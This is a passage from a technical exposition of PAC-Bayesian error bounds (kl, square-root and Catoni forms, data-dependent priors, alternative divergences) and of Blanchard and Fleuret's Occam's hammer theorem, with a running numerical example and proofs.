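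In the running example, n = 1000, δ = 0.05 and the training error is 5%. The posterior is the prior restricted to a set of prior mass 0.001, so its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1000) ≈ 6.9. Adding ln(2√1000/0.05) ≈ 7.1 and dividing by n gives a limit on kl of 14.05/1000 ≈ 0.0141. Inverting kl then bounds the mean true error by 9.5%, compared with 10.1% using the older constants.

If the learner ignores the data and keeps ρ = π, the KL divergence is zero and the formula reduces to Chernoff's bound for a single classifier, except for an extra ln(2√n) ≈ 4.1. In the example, this term raises the bound by about 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the bound would be 8.7%, the same as for one classifier picked from 1000 by a union bound. Seldin points out that a direct proof of Chernoff's bound avoids the term, but that proof doesn't use E_S[e^f], so it can't be combined with the change of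 measure. Maurer did not know whether the term is necessary. He names Markov's inequality as the loosest step and uses the lower limit √n to show that the other steps lose little. Removing the term, if that is possible, would take a completely different argument.

### The square-root form

As for a single classifier, Pinsker's inequality turns the kl bound into an explicit one:

R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

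This bound has the same form as McAllester's 2003 theorem, with a smaller constant. In the running example it gives 13.4%, where McAllester's gives 14.7%. Using Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound from 9.5% to 13.4%.

A sharper estimate, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q below p, keeps most of the advantage. Abbreviate K = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ). Seldin derives from it that, on the same good samples,

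R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ)/(1 − λ/2) + K / ( nλ(1 − λ/2) ) for every λ between 0 and 2.

This bound follows from the Seeger–Maurer bound by algebra alone, so the learner may choose λ after seeing the data without adding a penalty. In the running example, the best value is 0.52, which gives a bound of 10.4%. For fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the right side is a Gibbs posterior with weights π(h) · exp(−λnR̂(h)), so a program can alternate between updating ρ and updating λ. The sharper bound leads to a posterior that depends somewhat more on the data: at λ = 0.52, each extra training mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by about 0.59, compared with 0.68 under McAllester's bound.

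Another explicit form, R̂(ρ) + √(2R̂(ρ)K/n) + 2K/n, needs no λ and gives 11.6% here. Alquier prints it with 2n in place of n. That can't be right, because it would give 9.1%, less than the Seeger–Maurer bound that this form is meant to relax.

### Catoni's bound with fixed λ

Olivier Catoni's bound uses a simpler f, namely λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) for some λ > 0. By Hoeffding's lemma, E_S[e^f] is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for every classifier. Substituting this in the theorem and dividing by λ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

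R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Here f is linear in the errors, so the proof needs no convexity step, and the ln(2√n) term disappears. With f = −λR̂, equality in the change-of-measure inequality holds at the best posterior, which is the Gibbs posterior with this λ for both finite and continuous classes. The minimum of R̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ is −(1/λ) ln E_π[exp(−λR̂)].

λ has to be fixed before the sample is drawn, because each λ has its own f, and hence its own M(S) and its own set of bad samples. But the best choice, λ = √( 8n(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) ), depends on the posterior. In the running example, guessing a KL divergence of 6.9 in advance gives λ = 281 and a bound of 12.0%, the same as Hoeffding's bound with a union bound over 1000 classifiers. If the posterior turned out to have a KL divergence of 20 at the same training error, λ = 281 would give a bound of 16.7%, while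 the best λ would give 15.7%.

To choose λ after seeing the data, one can fix a list of L values in advance and apply a union bound over it, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(L/δ). Alquier compares two lists. Using every whole number from 1 to n adds ln n, and the bound in the example becomes 14.2%. There are only about ln n powers of e up to n, so using those instead adds roughly ln ln n. For n = 1000 there are seven, from 1 to 403. The largest gives the best bound here, 13.0%, which is slightly better than the square-root form. Alquier warns that the square-root form can still be tighter for small samples because its constants are smaller.

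Most of the remaining looseness comes from Hoeffding's lemma, and in his 2007 monograph Catoni removed it. Set a = λ/n and take

f(h, S) = −n · ln( 1 − (1 − e^(−a)) R(h) ) − anR̂(h).

Each example multiplies e^(−anR̂(h)) by e^(−a) if h gets it wrong and by 1 if not, so its mean factor is 1 − (1 − e^(−a))R(h). The n factors are independent, and E_S[e^f] is therefore exactly 1. Since f is convex in the errors, the theorem gives

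R(ρ) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −aR̂(ρ) − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ) / (1 − e^(−a)).

In the running example, fixing λ = 590 in advance gives a bound of 8.7%, the same as the kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. Using the list of seven powers of e instead gives 9.5%.

| Bound on the mean true error (n = 1000, 5% training error, KL 6.9, δ = 0.05) | How λ is chosen | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeger–Maurer, kl form | no λ | 9.5% |
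| Square-root form | no λ | 13.4% |
| Seldin's form with λ | after seeing the data, free | 10.4% |
| Catoni with Hoeffding's lemma | 281, fixed in advance | 12.0% |
| Catoni with Hoeffding's lemma | best of seven listed values | 13.0% |
| Catoni 2007 | 590, fixed in advance | 8.7% |
| Catoni 2007 | best of seven listed values | 9.5% |

The 8.7% depends on a lucky guess of λ. Without one, the kl form and Catoni's 2007 bound come out level.

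All of these follow from one statement by Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand, in which f is n times any convex function comparing training and true error. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still treats it as the common source of McAllester's, Seeger's, Maurer's and Catoni's bounds. Alquier reports that researchers have looked for a better comparison function than kl, but that, apart from the ln(2√n) term, none seems to improve on it on average over samples. The same proof works for pairs of classifiers. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) applies it to two classifiers drawn independently from the posterior, which doubles the KL divergence, to bound how often they disagree. The disagreement rate and the mean error together bound the error of the majority vote.

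### Where the proof can fail

**A prior that depends on the data.** Step 2 exchanges two averages, which is valid only if the prior is the same for every sample. In Seldin's example, a learner predicts students' birthdays from their ID numbers and finds a mapping that fits all 1000 examples but has a true error of at least a quarter. Suppose the learner chooses its prior after seeing the data and puts all the weight on that mapping. The KL divergence is then zero because the posterior equals the prior, and the Seeger–Maurer formula gives a true error of at most 0.7%. In the proof, M(S) should stay below 2√n/δ ≈ 1265 on 95% of samples, but with this prior it is at least (4/3)^1000, a number with 125 digits, on every sample.

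The usual fix is to learn the prior from one part of the sample and compute the bound on the rest, an idea that Alquier traces to Seeger. The prior then doesn't depend on the second part. Splitting can loosen the bound when samples are small. If the running example uses half of its 1000 examples to learn the prior, the KL divergence has to drop from 6.9 to about 0.2 for the bound to return to 9.5%, since ln(2√n/δ) hardly shrinks while n halves. With large samples and large KL divergences that term matters little, and splitting in half tightens the bound once the better prior more than halves the divergence.

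Dziugaite and Roy instead let the prior depend on the whole sample, but only weakly. They require the choice of prior to be differentially private, meaning that replacing any one example changes the probability that the chosen prior lies in any given set by a factor of at most e^η. As Alquier states the theorem, the limit on kl then increases by η²/2 + η√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)), and 2√n becomes 4√n. For η = 0.1 and n = 1000, the added terms come to 0.0097, compared with a total of 0.0141 in the running example, so the private prior has to reduce the KL divergence a good deal to be worthwhile.

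The prior may also depend on the unknown data distribution, as long as it does not depend on the sample. Catoni's "localised" prior, for example, has weights proportional to exp(−βR(h)). The KL divergence from this prior cannot be computed, but Catoni bounds it by quantities that can be computed from the data.

**Unbounded losses.** The same bounds apply to losses other than zero-one error, such as squared prediction error. If the loss on one example lies between 0 and C, the middle term of Catoni's bound becomes λC²/(8n), which grows without limit as C increases. Maurer's constant also depends on losses lying between 0 and 1. The general theorem still holds for unbounded losses, but using it requires a different bound on E_S[e^f]. If f contains the absolute gap between training and true loss and the loss has heavy tails, E_S[e^f] can be infinite, which makes the theorem's bound infinite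 too.

If the posterior ρ gives any weight to classifiers outside the prior's support, the KL divergence is infinite. M(S) is an average over the prior, so those classifiers don't affect it. Putting just 1% of the posterior's weight on such classifiers makes the divergence infinite, although that 1% can raise the mean error rate by at most one percentage point.

This matters most for continuous classes, where it rules out posteriors concentrated on a single classifier. Suppose the classifiers have d real parameters, the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the posterior is a Gaussian centred at m with standard deviation s. Then

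KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) · ( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

The KL divergence grows without limit as s shrinks to zero, with each tenfold reduction adding about 2.3 per parameter. Alquier uses s = σ/√n, which for ten parameters and n = 1000 gives a divergence of about 29.5 plus the term for the distance of m from zero. The posterior therefore has to stay somewhat spread out, so the bound is good only if the classifiers near m also do well on the training data.

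### Other divergences

The KL divergence appears in these bounds because f stands in an exponent. A different inequality between posterior and prior means brings in a different divergence. Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, presents a bound that he and Alquier proved with Hölder's inequality in place of Donsker and Varadhan's. Let Δ(h) be the absolute gap between true and training loss, and take p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The posterior mean of Δ equals the prior mean of θΔ, so

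E_ρ[Δ] ≤ ( E_π[θ^p] )^(1/p) · ( E_π[Δ^q] )^(1/q).

The last factor doesn't depend on ρ, so a single application of Markov's inequality bounds it by (V/δ)^(1/q) with probability at least 1 − δ, where V is the mean of Δ^q over both the samples and the prior. The data can be dependent and the loss unbounded, as long as V is finite.

With p = q = 2, this more general bound on the gap grows like 1/√δ instead of √(ln(1/δ)), and it contains the mean square of the density ratio instead of the mean of its logarithm. In the running example the mean square is 1000 and V is at most 1/(4n), so the gap is at most 2.2, which is useless because error rates differ by at most 1. Higher moments can tighten the bound when they exist. With q = 20, and Hoeffding's inequality to limit V, the bound on the mean true error is 13.1%, slightly better than the square-root form. The method suits data with only a few finite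 moments, for which the KL-based bounds may give no guarantee.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, handle many divergences with the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same operation to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. Their operation records only whether the drawn classifier falls in some set B. If B has prior weight q and posterior weight p, the divergence between two coin flips with success rates p and q is at most the divergence between posterior and prior. Solving for p limits how much weight a posterior can put on a set with low prior weight.

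Let B have a prior weight of one in a million, and let the posterior be that of the running example, whose density ratio is 1000 on its set and zero elsewhere.

- The KL version, with a divergence of 6.9, only shows that the posterior weight of B is at most 55%.
- The chi-squared version, which uses the mean square of the density ratio, gives 3.2%.
- The version with the "hockey-stick" divergence, which measures how far the density ratio rises above a threshold γ, gives 0.1% for γ = 1000. This is exact when B lies inside the posterior's set.

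The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it can stay small even when the ratio is very large on part of the posterior's weight. The other divergences penalise such large ratios, and they give stronger bounds when the ratio is known to be moderate. Liu and colleagues match the best known inequality for the KL divergence and improve on earlier inequalities for several others, including the squared Hellinger and power divergences.

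Their averaged PAC-Bayesian bound uses a power divergence, built from the mean of θ^β under the prior for some β above 1. Its prior is the average of the algorithm's posteriors over samples. The bound also covers unbounded losses whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. For error rates it is loose, because ln(1/δ) and the divergence term are not under a square root. If the prior in the running example is such an average, the bound on the mean true error is 22.2% with β = 1.3, which is about the best choice, compared with 13.4% for the square-root form.

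## Occam's hammer: from a family of bad events to one guarantee

The change-of-measure proof needs, for every classifier, an exponential quantity whose mean has a known upper bound, so it cannot directly use error bounds proved in some other way. Blanchard and Fleuret's theorem can. It takes a bound for each classifier as given and determines the confidence level at which to evaluate the bound of a classifier drawn after seeing the data. They were working on a research challenge about errors in many simultaneous tests, and they named the result after Occam's razor, which it generalises.

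### Bad events

For a classifier h and a level α between 0 and 1, the bad event B(h, α) is the set of samples on which the level-α error bound for h fails. With Chernoff's bound,

B(h, α) = { S : kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) > ln(1/α)/n },

where the divergence again counts as zero if the training error is above the true error. (The 2007 paper prints ≤ instead of >, which would describe the samples on which the bound holds.) The theorem requires three things of the family, apart from technical conditions that make the probabilities well defined:

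- for each fixed h, a sample falls in B(h, α) with probability at most α;
- B(h, 0) is empty;
- B(h, α) grows with α, so a sample that is bad at one level is also bad at every higher level.

If a classifier has a true error of 8%, its Chernoff bound at level 5% on a sample of 1000 examples fails when it makes 59 mistakes or fewer. At level 0.005%, the bound fails only at 44 mistakes or fewer, so every sample that breaks it also breaks the 5% bound. Lower levels are safer but give weaker bounds. With 50 mistakes, the upper limit on the true error is 6.9% at level 5% and 8.7% at level 0.005%. The aim is therefore to use each bound at the highest level that the guarantee allows.

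McAllester's quantifier reversal lemma, whose proof uses each classifier's p-value p(h), starts from the same kind of family.

### The false prediction rate

Suppose the learner looks at S and returns a set A of classifiers. Let Λ be a fixed reference measure, and write |A| for the volume Λ(A). Λ can count classifiers when the list is finite, or be a probability distribution such as the prior when the class is continuous. A level function Δ(h, |A|) sets the level at which the bound for each h in A is applied. The level may depend on h and |A|, but the function Δ must be fixed before the data arrive.

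The false prediction rate is the share of A's volume made up of classifiers whose bounds at these levels fail on S. It is defined as zero if A has zero or infinite volume. The rate varies with the sample, and the theorem bounds its mean. That mean is also the probability that the bound fails for a classifier drawn uniformly from A, so the theorem gives a single-draw bound.

Selection causes the same problem for confidence intervals. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2022) describes a scientist who tests several vaccines and reports an interval only for those whose interval lies entirely above zero. If no vaccine works, every reported interval is wrong, even if each was a valid 95% interval before the selection. The expected share of wrong intervals in such a report is the false coverage rate, the counterpart of the mean false prediction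 rate.

### Sets of constant volume

The easy case is a learner whose set always has the same volume a. Let π be a prior density relative to Λ, so it integrates to 1 over all classifiers. Then using the bound for each classifier h at level min(δaπ(h), 1) keeps the mean false prediction rate at or below δ.

1. The rate is the volume of the failing classifiers in A, divided by a.
2. That volume is at most the volume of all failing classifiers, inside or outside A. After this step the learner's choice no longer matters.
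3. Take the mean over samples. The mean volume of failing classifiers is the integral over h of the probability that h's own bound fails.
4. The level δaπ(h) does not depend on the sample, so this probability is at most δaπ(h). Integrating over h gives δa, and dividing by a gives δ.

The proof also works if the volume varies but never falls below a, since dividing by a larger volume only lowers the rate. With a uniform prior, this is the argument for regions of guaranteed prior mass in the slides *Statistical Machine Learning*. Step 2 loses little if the learner returns exactly the failing classifiers, which the assumptions allow.

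### Sets whose volume depends on the data

Step 4 fails if the volume varies and we replace a by the volume that the learner returned, reading each bound at level δ|A|π(h). I will call δ|A|π(h) the linear level because it is proportional to the volume. The probability that h's bound fails is at most α when α is fixed in advance, but the linear level depends on the same sample that decides whether the bound fails. Blanchard and Roquain (2008), in *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, point out this gap in the heuristic argument for the linear level, which treats a random volume as a constant.

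The conclusion fails as well as the proof. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, give a construction that shows this with only two classifiers. Let Λ count classifiers, give each a prior weight of one half and set δ = 5%. The linear level is then 2.5% for a set of one and 5% for a set of two. Suppose that samples come in three types:

| What happens on the sample | Probability | Set the learner returns | Linear level | Share of the set that fails |
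|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, equally likely to be either, fails at 2.5%; the other holds at 5% | 5% | the failing one | 2.5% | all |
| Both hold at 2.5% but fail at 5% | 2.5% | both | 5% | all |
| Both hold at 5% | 92.5% | either | 2.5% | none |

Each classifier's family of bounds is valid. Its bound at 2.5% fails on half of the samples of the first type, or 2.5% of all samples, and its bound at 5% fails on another 2.5%. Yet the mean false prediction rate is 7.5% instead of 5%, because the learner returns a large set exactly when the failures occur only at the higher level.

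With K classifiers, the same construction raises the rate to δ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). For K = 1000 the sum is about 7.5, so a nominal 5% rate becomes 37%. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, proves for multiple testing that the linear level raises the error rate by at most this factor, and notes that no smaller factor is valid in general.

The two-classifier example is artificial, but the linear level can also fail on ordinary Gaussian data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of testing many hypotheses at once, uses the linear level with a uniform prior. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructs Gaussian models in which the expected share of mistaken rejections, divided by the nominal level q, grows without limit as q shrinks, so no constant correction factor can fix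 the procedure. The inflation is still much smaller than in the worst case. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proves that the expected share is at most of order q ln(1/q), however many tests there are.

The linear level is safe in two special situations. Blanchard and Roquain prove this for one of them, where the p-values are independent and the volume of the set never increases when a p-value rises. Classifiers evaluated on the same examples rarely have independent p-values, so this result seldom helps here.

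Bounds that come from e-values are the other exception. Suppose each classifier has a nonnegative quantity E(h) with mean at most 1, and its level-α bound fails only when E(h) reaches 1/α. By Markov's inequality, the bound then fails with probability at most α. At the linear level α = δ|A|π(h), failure requires δ|A|π(h)E(h) to be at least 1, so the indicator of failure is at most δ|A|π(h)E(h). Dividing by |A| cancels the volume, so the mean failure rate is at most δ under any selection, as Xu and colleagues show for confidence intervals. Hoeffding's bound is of this kind if the same λ is used at all levels, with E(h) = exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)) − λ²/(8n)). The usual Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds use the best λ for each level, and no single e-value reproduces them at all levels.

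For general families, Blanchard and Fleuret first describe a repair that discretises the volumes. They take a decreasing sequence of volumes a₁ > a₂ > … that tends to zero, and give each a weight Γ(a_k), with the weights adding up to 1. Band k contains the samples for which |A| is at least a_k but below a_(k−1), with no upper limit when k = 1. In that band they use the bounds at level δπ(h)a_kΓ(a_k). The constant-volume argument, applied with δΓ(a_k) in place of δ, shows that band k contributes at most δΓ(a_k) to the mean rate, so the total over all bands is at most δ.

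We can use the volumes 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A region with a thousandth of the prior mass then has its level divided by 8. The bound in the running example rises from 8.7% to 9.1%, a small increase for not having to know the volume in advance. A region nine times as large is rounded down to the same volume, so it gets no benefit from its size. A finer grid reduces this rounding loss but leaves less weight for each volume. The repair also covers only sets, whereas a learner may want a posterior that weights classifiers unevenly.

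### The theorem

The hammer handles both problems. Before seeing the data, fix a failure probability δ and

- a reference measure Λ on the classifiers;
- a complexity prior Π, which is a probability distribution over classifiers with density π relative to Λ;
- an inverse density prior Γ, which is a probability distribution over the positive numbers.

From Γ, compute the weighting function

β(x) = ∫₀ˣ u dΓ(u),

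and define the level function

Δ(h, x) = min( δπ(h)β(x), 1 ).

Now take any rule that turns a sample into a posterior with density θ relative to Λ. If one draws S, and then draws h from the posterior, the probability that

S ∈ B(h, Δ(h, 1/θ(h)))

is at most δ.

The drawn classifier h satisfies its own error bound at level δπ(h)β(1/θ(h)) with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together. If the posterior is uniform on a set A, its density on A is 1/|A|, so 1/θ(h) is the volume of A and the probability that the drawn classifier violates its bound is the mean false prediction rate. For other posteriors, 1/θ(h) is the volume of a set whose uniform distribution has the same density as the posterior at h. A common choice for Λ is the prior, which makes π(h) = 1 for every h and θ(h) the density ratio between posterior and prior.

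The theorem replaces the linear level's volume x with β(x). Since u is at most x throughout the integral, β(x) never exceeds x, so the hammer's level is never higher than the linear one. Blanchard and Roquain add that the two levels are equal at no more than one positive volume, and only if Γ puts all its weight there. They describe Γ as a kind of prior on the volumes the user expects. The choice of Γ determines the volumes at which the hammer's level is close to the linear one.

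For a Γ concentrated on a list of volumes, β(a_k) is the sum of a_jΓ(a_j) over all listed volumes no larger than a_k, whereas the discretised repair uses only the single term a_kΓ(a_k). (The paper writes the sum over j ≤ k, but since the volumes decrease it should run over j ≥ k.) Suppose the class is a list of 1000 classifiers with a uniform prior, and Γ gives each set size i from 1 to 1000 a weight proportional to 1/i. Then iΓ(i) is the same for every size, so the discretised level is constant while the hammer's level grows in proportion to the size. For a set of 100 classifiers, the hammer's level is 100 times the discretised level, and a drawn classifier with 5% training error gets a bound of 8.1% instead of 9.1%.

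### The proof

The proof in Blanchard and Fleuret's appendix uses integration by parts over the level sets of the posterior density. Fix a sample S, and let fail(h, x) be 1 if S lies in B(h, Δ(h, x)) and 0 otherwise. The posterior weight of the classifiers whose bounds fail is then

F(S) = ∫ fail(h, 1/θ(h)) θ(h) dΛ(h),

and the theorem states that the mean of F(S) over samples is at most δ.

1. Write the density as an integral over thresholds y. Since the integral of 1/y² from 1/θ to infinity is θ,

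   F(S) = ∫ ∫_{y ≥ 1/θ(h)} fail(h, 1/θ(h)) y⁻² dy dΛ(h).

   For each y, the inner condition selects the classifiers with density at least 1/y. They form a set of volume at most y, because the total posterior weight is 1. This cuts an uneven posterior into a stack of sets, each with a fixed threshold that does not depend on the data.
2. Replace fail(h, 1/θ(h)) by fail(h, y). Within the integral, y is at least 1/θ(h). The weighting function β never decreases, so the level at y is at least as high as the level at 1/θ(h). Bad events grow with the level, so a bound that fails at 1/θ(h) also fails at y, and the replacement can only increase the integral.
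3. Drop the condition y ≥ 1/θ(h). This adds nonnegative terms and leaves

   F(S) ≤ ∫₀^∞ y⁻² ∫ fail(h, y) dΛ(h) dy.

   This corresponds to step 2 of the constant-volume proof, which counts failing classifiers everywhere and not only in A.
4. Take the mean over samples and exchange the integrals, which is allowed because everything is nonnegative. For fixed h and y, the mean of fail(h, y) is the probability of a bad event at a level fixed in advance. It is therefore at most δπ(h)β(y).
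5. Integrate over h. The density π integrates to 1, so the mean of F(S) is at most δ times the integral of β(y)/y² over all positive y.
6. Insert the definition of β and exchange the integrals again:

   ∫₀^∞ y⁻² β(y) dy = ∫ u ( ∫_u^∞ y⁻² dy ) dΓ(u) = ∫ u · (1/u) dΓ(u) = 1.

   The mean of F(S) is at most δ, which completes the proof.

The linear level failed at step 4 because it used a data-dependent volume in a probability statement that needs a fixed one. Here y is a variable of integration, and steps 1 to 3 have moved all dependence on the data out of the level.

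With the linear level β(y) = y, the integral in step 6 becomes that of 1/y, which is infinite. If the volumes always lie between a and b, one can set β to zero below a and keep it constant above b, which makes the integral 1 + ln(b/a). Using the linear level for volumes between 0.001 and 1 can therefore raise the failure probability by a factor of at most 7.9. For sets of 1 to 1000 classifiers, the exact factor is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5. Wang obtains it from a discrete version of the proof, which replaces step 1 by writing 1/R as the sum of 1/(r(r + 1)) over all whole numbers r ≥ R.

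Blanchard and Roquain reduce the argument to a lemma. If U is a p-value and V is any positive random quantity, however the two depend on each other, then the mean of 1/V, counted as 0 unless U ≤ cβ(V), is at most c. In Occam's hammer, U is the p-value of a classifier and V is the volume. The proof also covers any level function δG(h, y) that never decreases in y, as long as the integral of G(h, y)/y² over all h and y is at most 1. For instance, Γ may differ from one classifier to another.

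The right side in step 3 depends only on the sample, so it bounds F(S) for every posterior at once, and its mean is at most δ. When Blanchard and Fleuret use Markov's inequality to separate an unlucky sample from an unlucky draw, the result therefore holds for all posteriors simultaneously, and a learner may compare many of them on the same data before drawing. If the learner draws ten classifiers from θ and keeps the one with the best bound, the kept classifier no longer has distribution θ. Its density is at most 10θ(h), however, so using 10θ(h) in place of θ(h) restores the guarantee.

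### Why a denser posterior needs a lower level

The level Δ(h, 1/θ(h)) falls as the density θ(h) rises, so classifiers on which the posterior concentrates get weaker bounds. Suppose instead that every bound is used at level 5%. The classifiers whose bounds fail then have at most 5% of the mass of the prior Λ, on average over samples. A posterior with density at most 1 puts no more than 5% of its weight on them on average, but one with density 20 could put all its weight there, making the guarantee worthless. To keep that average weight to 5% when the density is 20, the failing classifiers must have at most 0.25% of the prior mass on average, which means using their bounds at level 0.25% or lower.

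The level at which the bound is evaluated depends on the posterior's density with respect to the prior at the drawn classifier. For example, a posterior might put 90% of its weight on a region with a thousandth of the prior mass and spread the rest over the remaining classifiers. Its density is then 900 in the region and about 0.1 elsewhere. The bound is evaluated at level δβ(1/900) for a classifier drawn from the region and at about δβ(10) for one drawn from elsewhere, which is much higher for most choices of Γ. An averaged PAC-Bayesian bound would instead use a single KL divergence for the whole posterior, here 5.9.

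For a given Γ, the theorem cannot do better in general. Blanchard and Fleuret construct a case of exact equality in which the classifiers are the points of a circle of circumference 1. Chance picks a volume V from Γ and a random starting point, and the learner returns the arc of length V that begins there. The data are such that the classifiers in the first δV of the arc have bounds that fail at level δβ(V), the level the hammer prescribes. Each classifier lies in this failing part, with V no larger than v, with probability

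∫₀ᵛ δu dΓ(u) = δβ(v),

exactly as often as its own family of bounds allows. A share δ of the returned set thus fails on every sample.

This example relies on an unusual dependence between classifiers. Blanchard and Fleuret left open whether jointly Gaussian data could also attain equality, and Wei's result suggests that they can't in one common setting. For K tests with Γ(i) proportional to 1/i, the hammer's level equals the linear level with δ divided by roughly ln K. If the tests are Gaussian and the learner selects by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at that reduced level, the expected share of mistaken rejections goes to zero as K grows, while the hammer's guarantee stays at δ.

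### The union bound as a special case

Suppose the class is countable, Λ is the counting measure, and the algorithm returns a single classifier. The posterior then has density 1 at that classifier, so the volume is always 1. If Γ puts all its weight on 1, then β(x) is 0 for x < 1 and 1 for x ≥ 1, so the level is δπ(h). By the theorem, the returned classifier satisfies its bound at level δπ(h) with probability at least 1 − δ, for any selection rule.

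This is equivalent to the union bound with a prior, which covers all classifiers simultaneously, because the selection rule may pick out failures, as in Maurer's argument about posteriors. Putting all of Γ's weight on another volume a recovers the constant-volume result in the same way.

PAC-Bayesian bounds do not reduce to the union bound so neatly. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that the Seeger–Maurer bound keeps its extra ln(2√n) term even when the posterior puts all its weight on one classifier. The hammer avoids the extra term here because a Γ concentrated on one volume commits the learner to that volume beforehand. Any posterior with a density above 1/a would have level zero and therefore no guarantee. To keep the density open, the learner needs a more spread-out Γ and has to accept a lower level.

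### Plugging in other bounds

The proof uses only the probabilities of the bad events. Blanchard and Fleuret observe that the PAC-Bayesian bounds of their time all combined a bound on exponential moments with the change-of-measure inequality (which their paper prints with the sign reversed). Occam's hammer requires neither, so the bound for single classifiers can be proved by any method.

For error rates, the natural candidate is Langford's binomial tail inversion. It requires no additional proof, and in the running example it lowers the bound from 8.7% to 8.2% for a classifier drawn from a region that always has a thousandth of the prior mass.

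The slides *Statistical Machine Learning* mention that, instead of fixed classifiers, the pool can also contain whole learning methods, each with a bound suited to its own model, such as one based on the VC dimension.

The hammer also applies to losses without finite exponential moments. If the loss has a standard deviation of at most σ, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the gap between true and training loss by σ/√(nα) at level α, and this family of bounds satisfies all three conditions. Lowering the level from δ to δ/1000 makes the bound about 32 times larger, from 0.14σ to 4.5σ for n = 1000 and δ = 0.05. The hammer lowers the level by the same factor for any bound, but the effect on the result depends on how fast the probability of large deviations falls. The density enters through its logarithm with Chernoff's bound and through its square root with Chebyshev's.

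## Choosing the two priors and the weighting function they give

A poor choice of the complexity prior Π or the inverse density prior Γ leaves the guarantee of Occam's hammer true but makes it weak. Chernoff's bound depends on ln(1/level)/n, so the logarithm of the level measures the loss. With x = 1/θ(h), and as long as the level stays below its cap of 1,

ln(1/level) = ln(1/δ) + ln( θ(h)/π(h) ) + ln( x/β(x) ).

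In the middle term, θ and π are both densities relative to the reference measure Λ, so Λ cancels in the ratio θ(h)/π(h). This ratio is how many times more likely the posterior is than Π to pick h. Π therefore divides the confidence among classifiers, as in the union bound. Doubling the prior density throughout a region lowers the log of the ratio by ln 2 ≈ 0.7 for every classifier in it, but the extra prior mass has to come from other regions.

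The last term is the extra penalty, which depends on h only through the posterior's density at h. Γ determines this penalty through the weighting function β, and so divides confidence among the densities the posterior might have. From here on, Λ is the prior itself, so π(h) = 1 and the middle term is ln θ(h).

### Two rules for the extra cost

Let ℓ = ln θ, and let c(ℓ) be the extra cost at that density, so that β(x) = x · e^(−c(ℓ)) with x = e^(−ℓ). The proof of the theorem showed that β(t)/t² integrates to 1 over all positive t. Substituting t = e^(−ℓ) turns this into

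∫ e^(−c(ℓ)) dℓ = 1, over all real ℓ.

So e^(−c) is a probability density over ln θ. The area under it is 1 for every Γ, so if one Γ gives a lower c than another at some values of θ, it must give a higher c at others. Blanchard and Roquain observe the same trade-off for multiple tests.

The second rule is that β never decreases, which means that the total ℓ + c(ℓ) never falls as the density rises. Any β that satisfies both rules comes from an inverse density prior, the one that gives the small interval du the weight dβ(u)/u. One can therefore choose c first, within these rules, and derive Γ from it.

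Since β(x) never exceeds x, c is never negative. It reaches zero only for a point mass, at a single density.

A constant extra cost C at every density would require a β proportional to x, for which the area is infinite. Over a limited range of densities, from θ₁ to θ₂, it is possible. The range itself takes an area of e^(−C) · ln(θ₂/θ₁). By the second rule, the total cost at lower densities is at most the total cost at θ₁, which takes up at least another e^(−C). Since the whole area is 1,

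C ≥ ln( 1 + ln(θ₂/θ₁) ).

For densities from 1 to 1000 the minimum c is 2.1, and from 1 to a million it is 2.7. To cover all densities, c has to keep growing with θ. Growth like ln ln θ is just too slow, because 1/ℓ has an infinite integral, but 2 ln ln θ is enough.

### A catalogue of inverse density priors

**Point mass.** If Γ puts all its weight on a, then β(x) = a for x ≥ a and β(x) = 0 below. The total penalty is ln(1/a) for every density up to 1/a. If the posterior density turns out to be one tenth of 1/a, the penalty is therefore 2.3 larger than necessary, and if the density exceeds 1/a, there is no guarantee.

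**Power law.** Blanchard and Fleuret use the density (1/k) · u^(1/k − 1) on the interval from 0 to 1, for some k > 0. Multiplying by u and integrating gives

β(x) = x^(1 + 1/k) / (k + 1) for x ≤ 1,

and β stays at 1/(k + 1) for larger x. For θ ≥ 1 the extra cost is ln(k + 1) + (ln θ)/k. Under this Γ, ln(1/u) has mean k, so a larger k suits a denser posterior.

A uniform Γ is the power law with k = 1, so β(x) = x²/2 and the extra term is ln 2 + ln θ. This doubles the density's contribution from ln θ to 2 ln θ, because Γ puts only a thousandth of its weight on values of u below 0.001.

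**Log-uniform.** Spreading ln u evenly between ln ε and 0 gives Γ the density 1/(u ln(1/ε)) on [ε, 1], and

β(x) = (x − ε) / ln(1/ε) for x between ε and 1.

When x is well above ε, the extra term is close to ln ln(1/ε). It grows to infinity as x approaches ε, and denser posteriors get no guarantee. Putting a fraction 1/(1 + ln(1/ε)) of the weight on ε itself and shrinking the rest in proportion keeps the term finite at ε. Then β(x) = x/(1 + ln(1/ε)) on the whole range, and the extra term is constant and equal to the minimum derived above.

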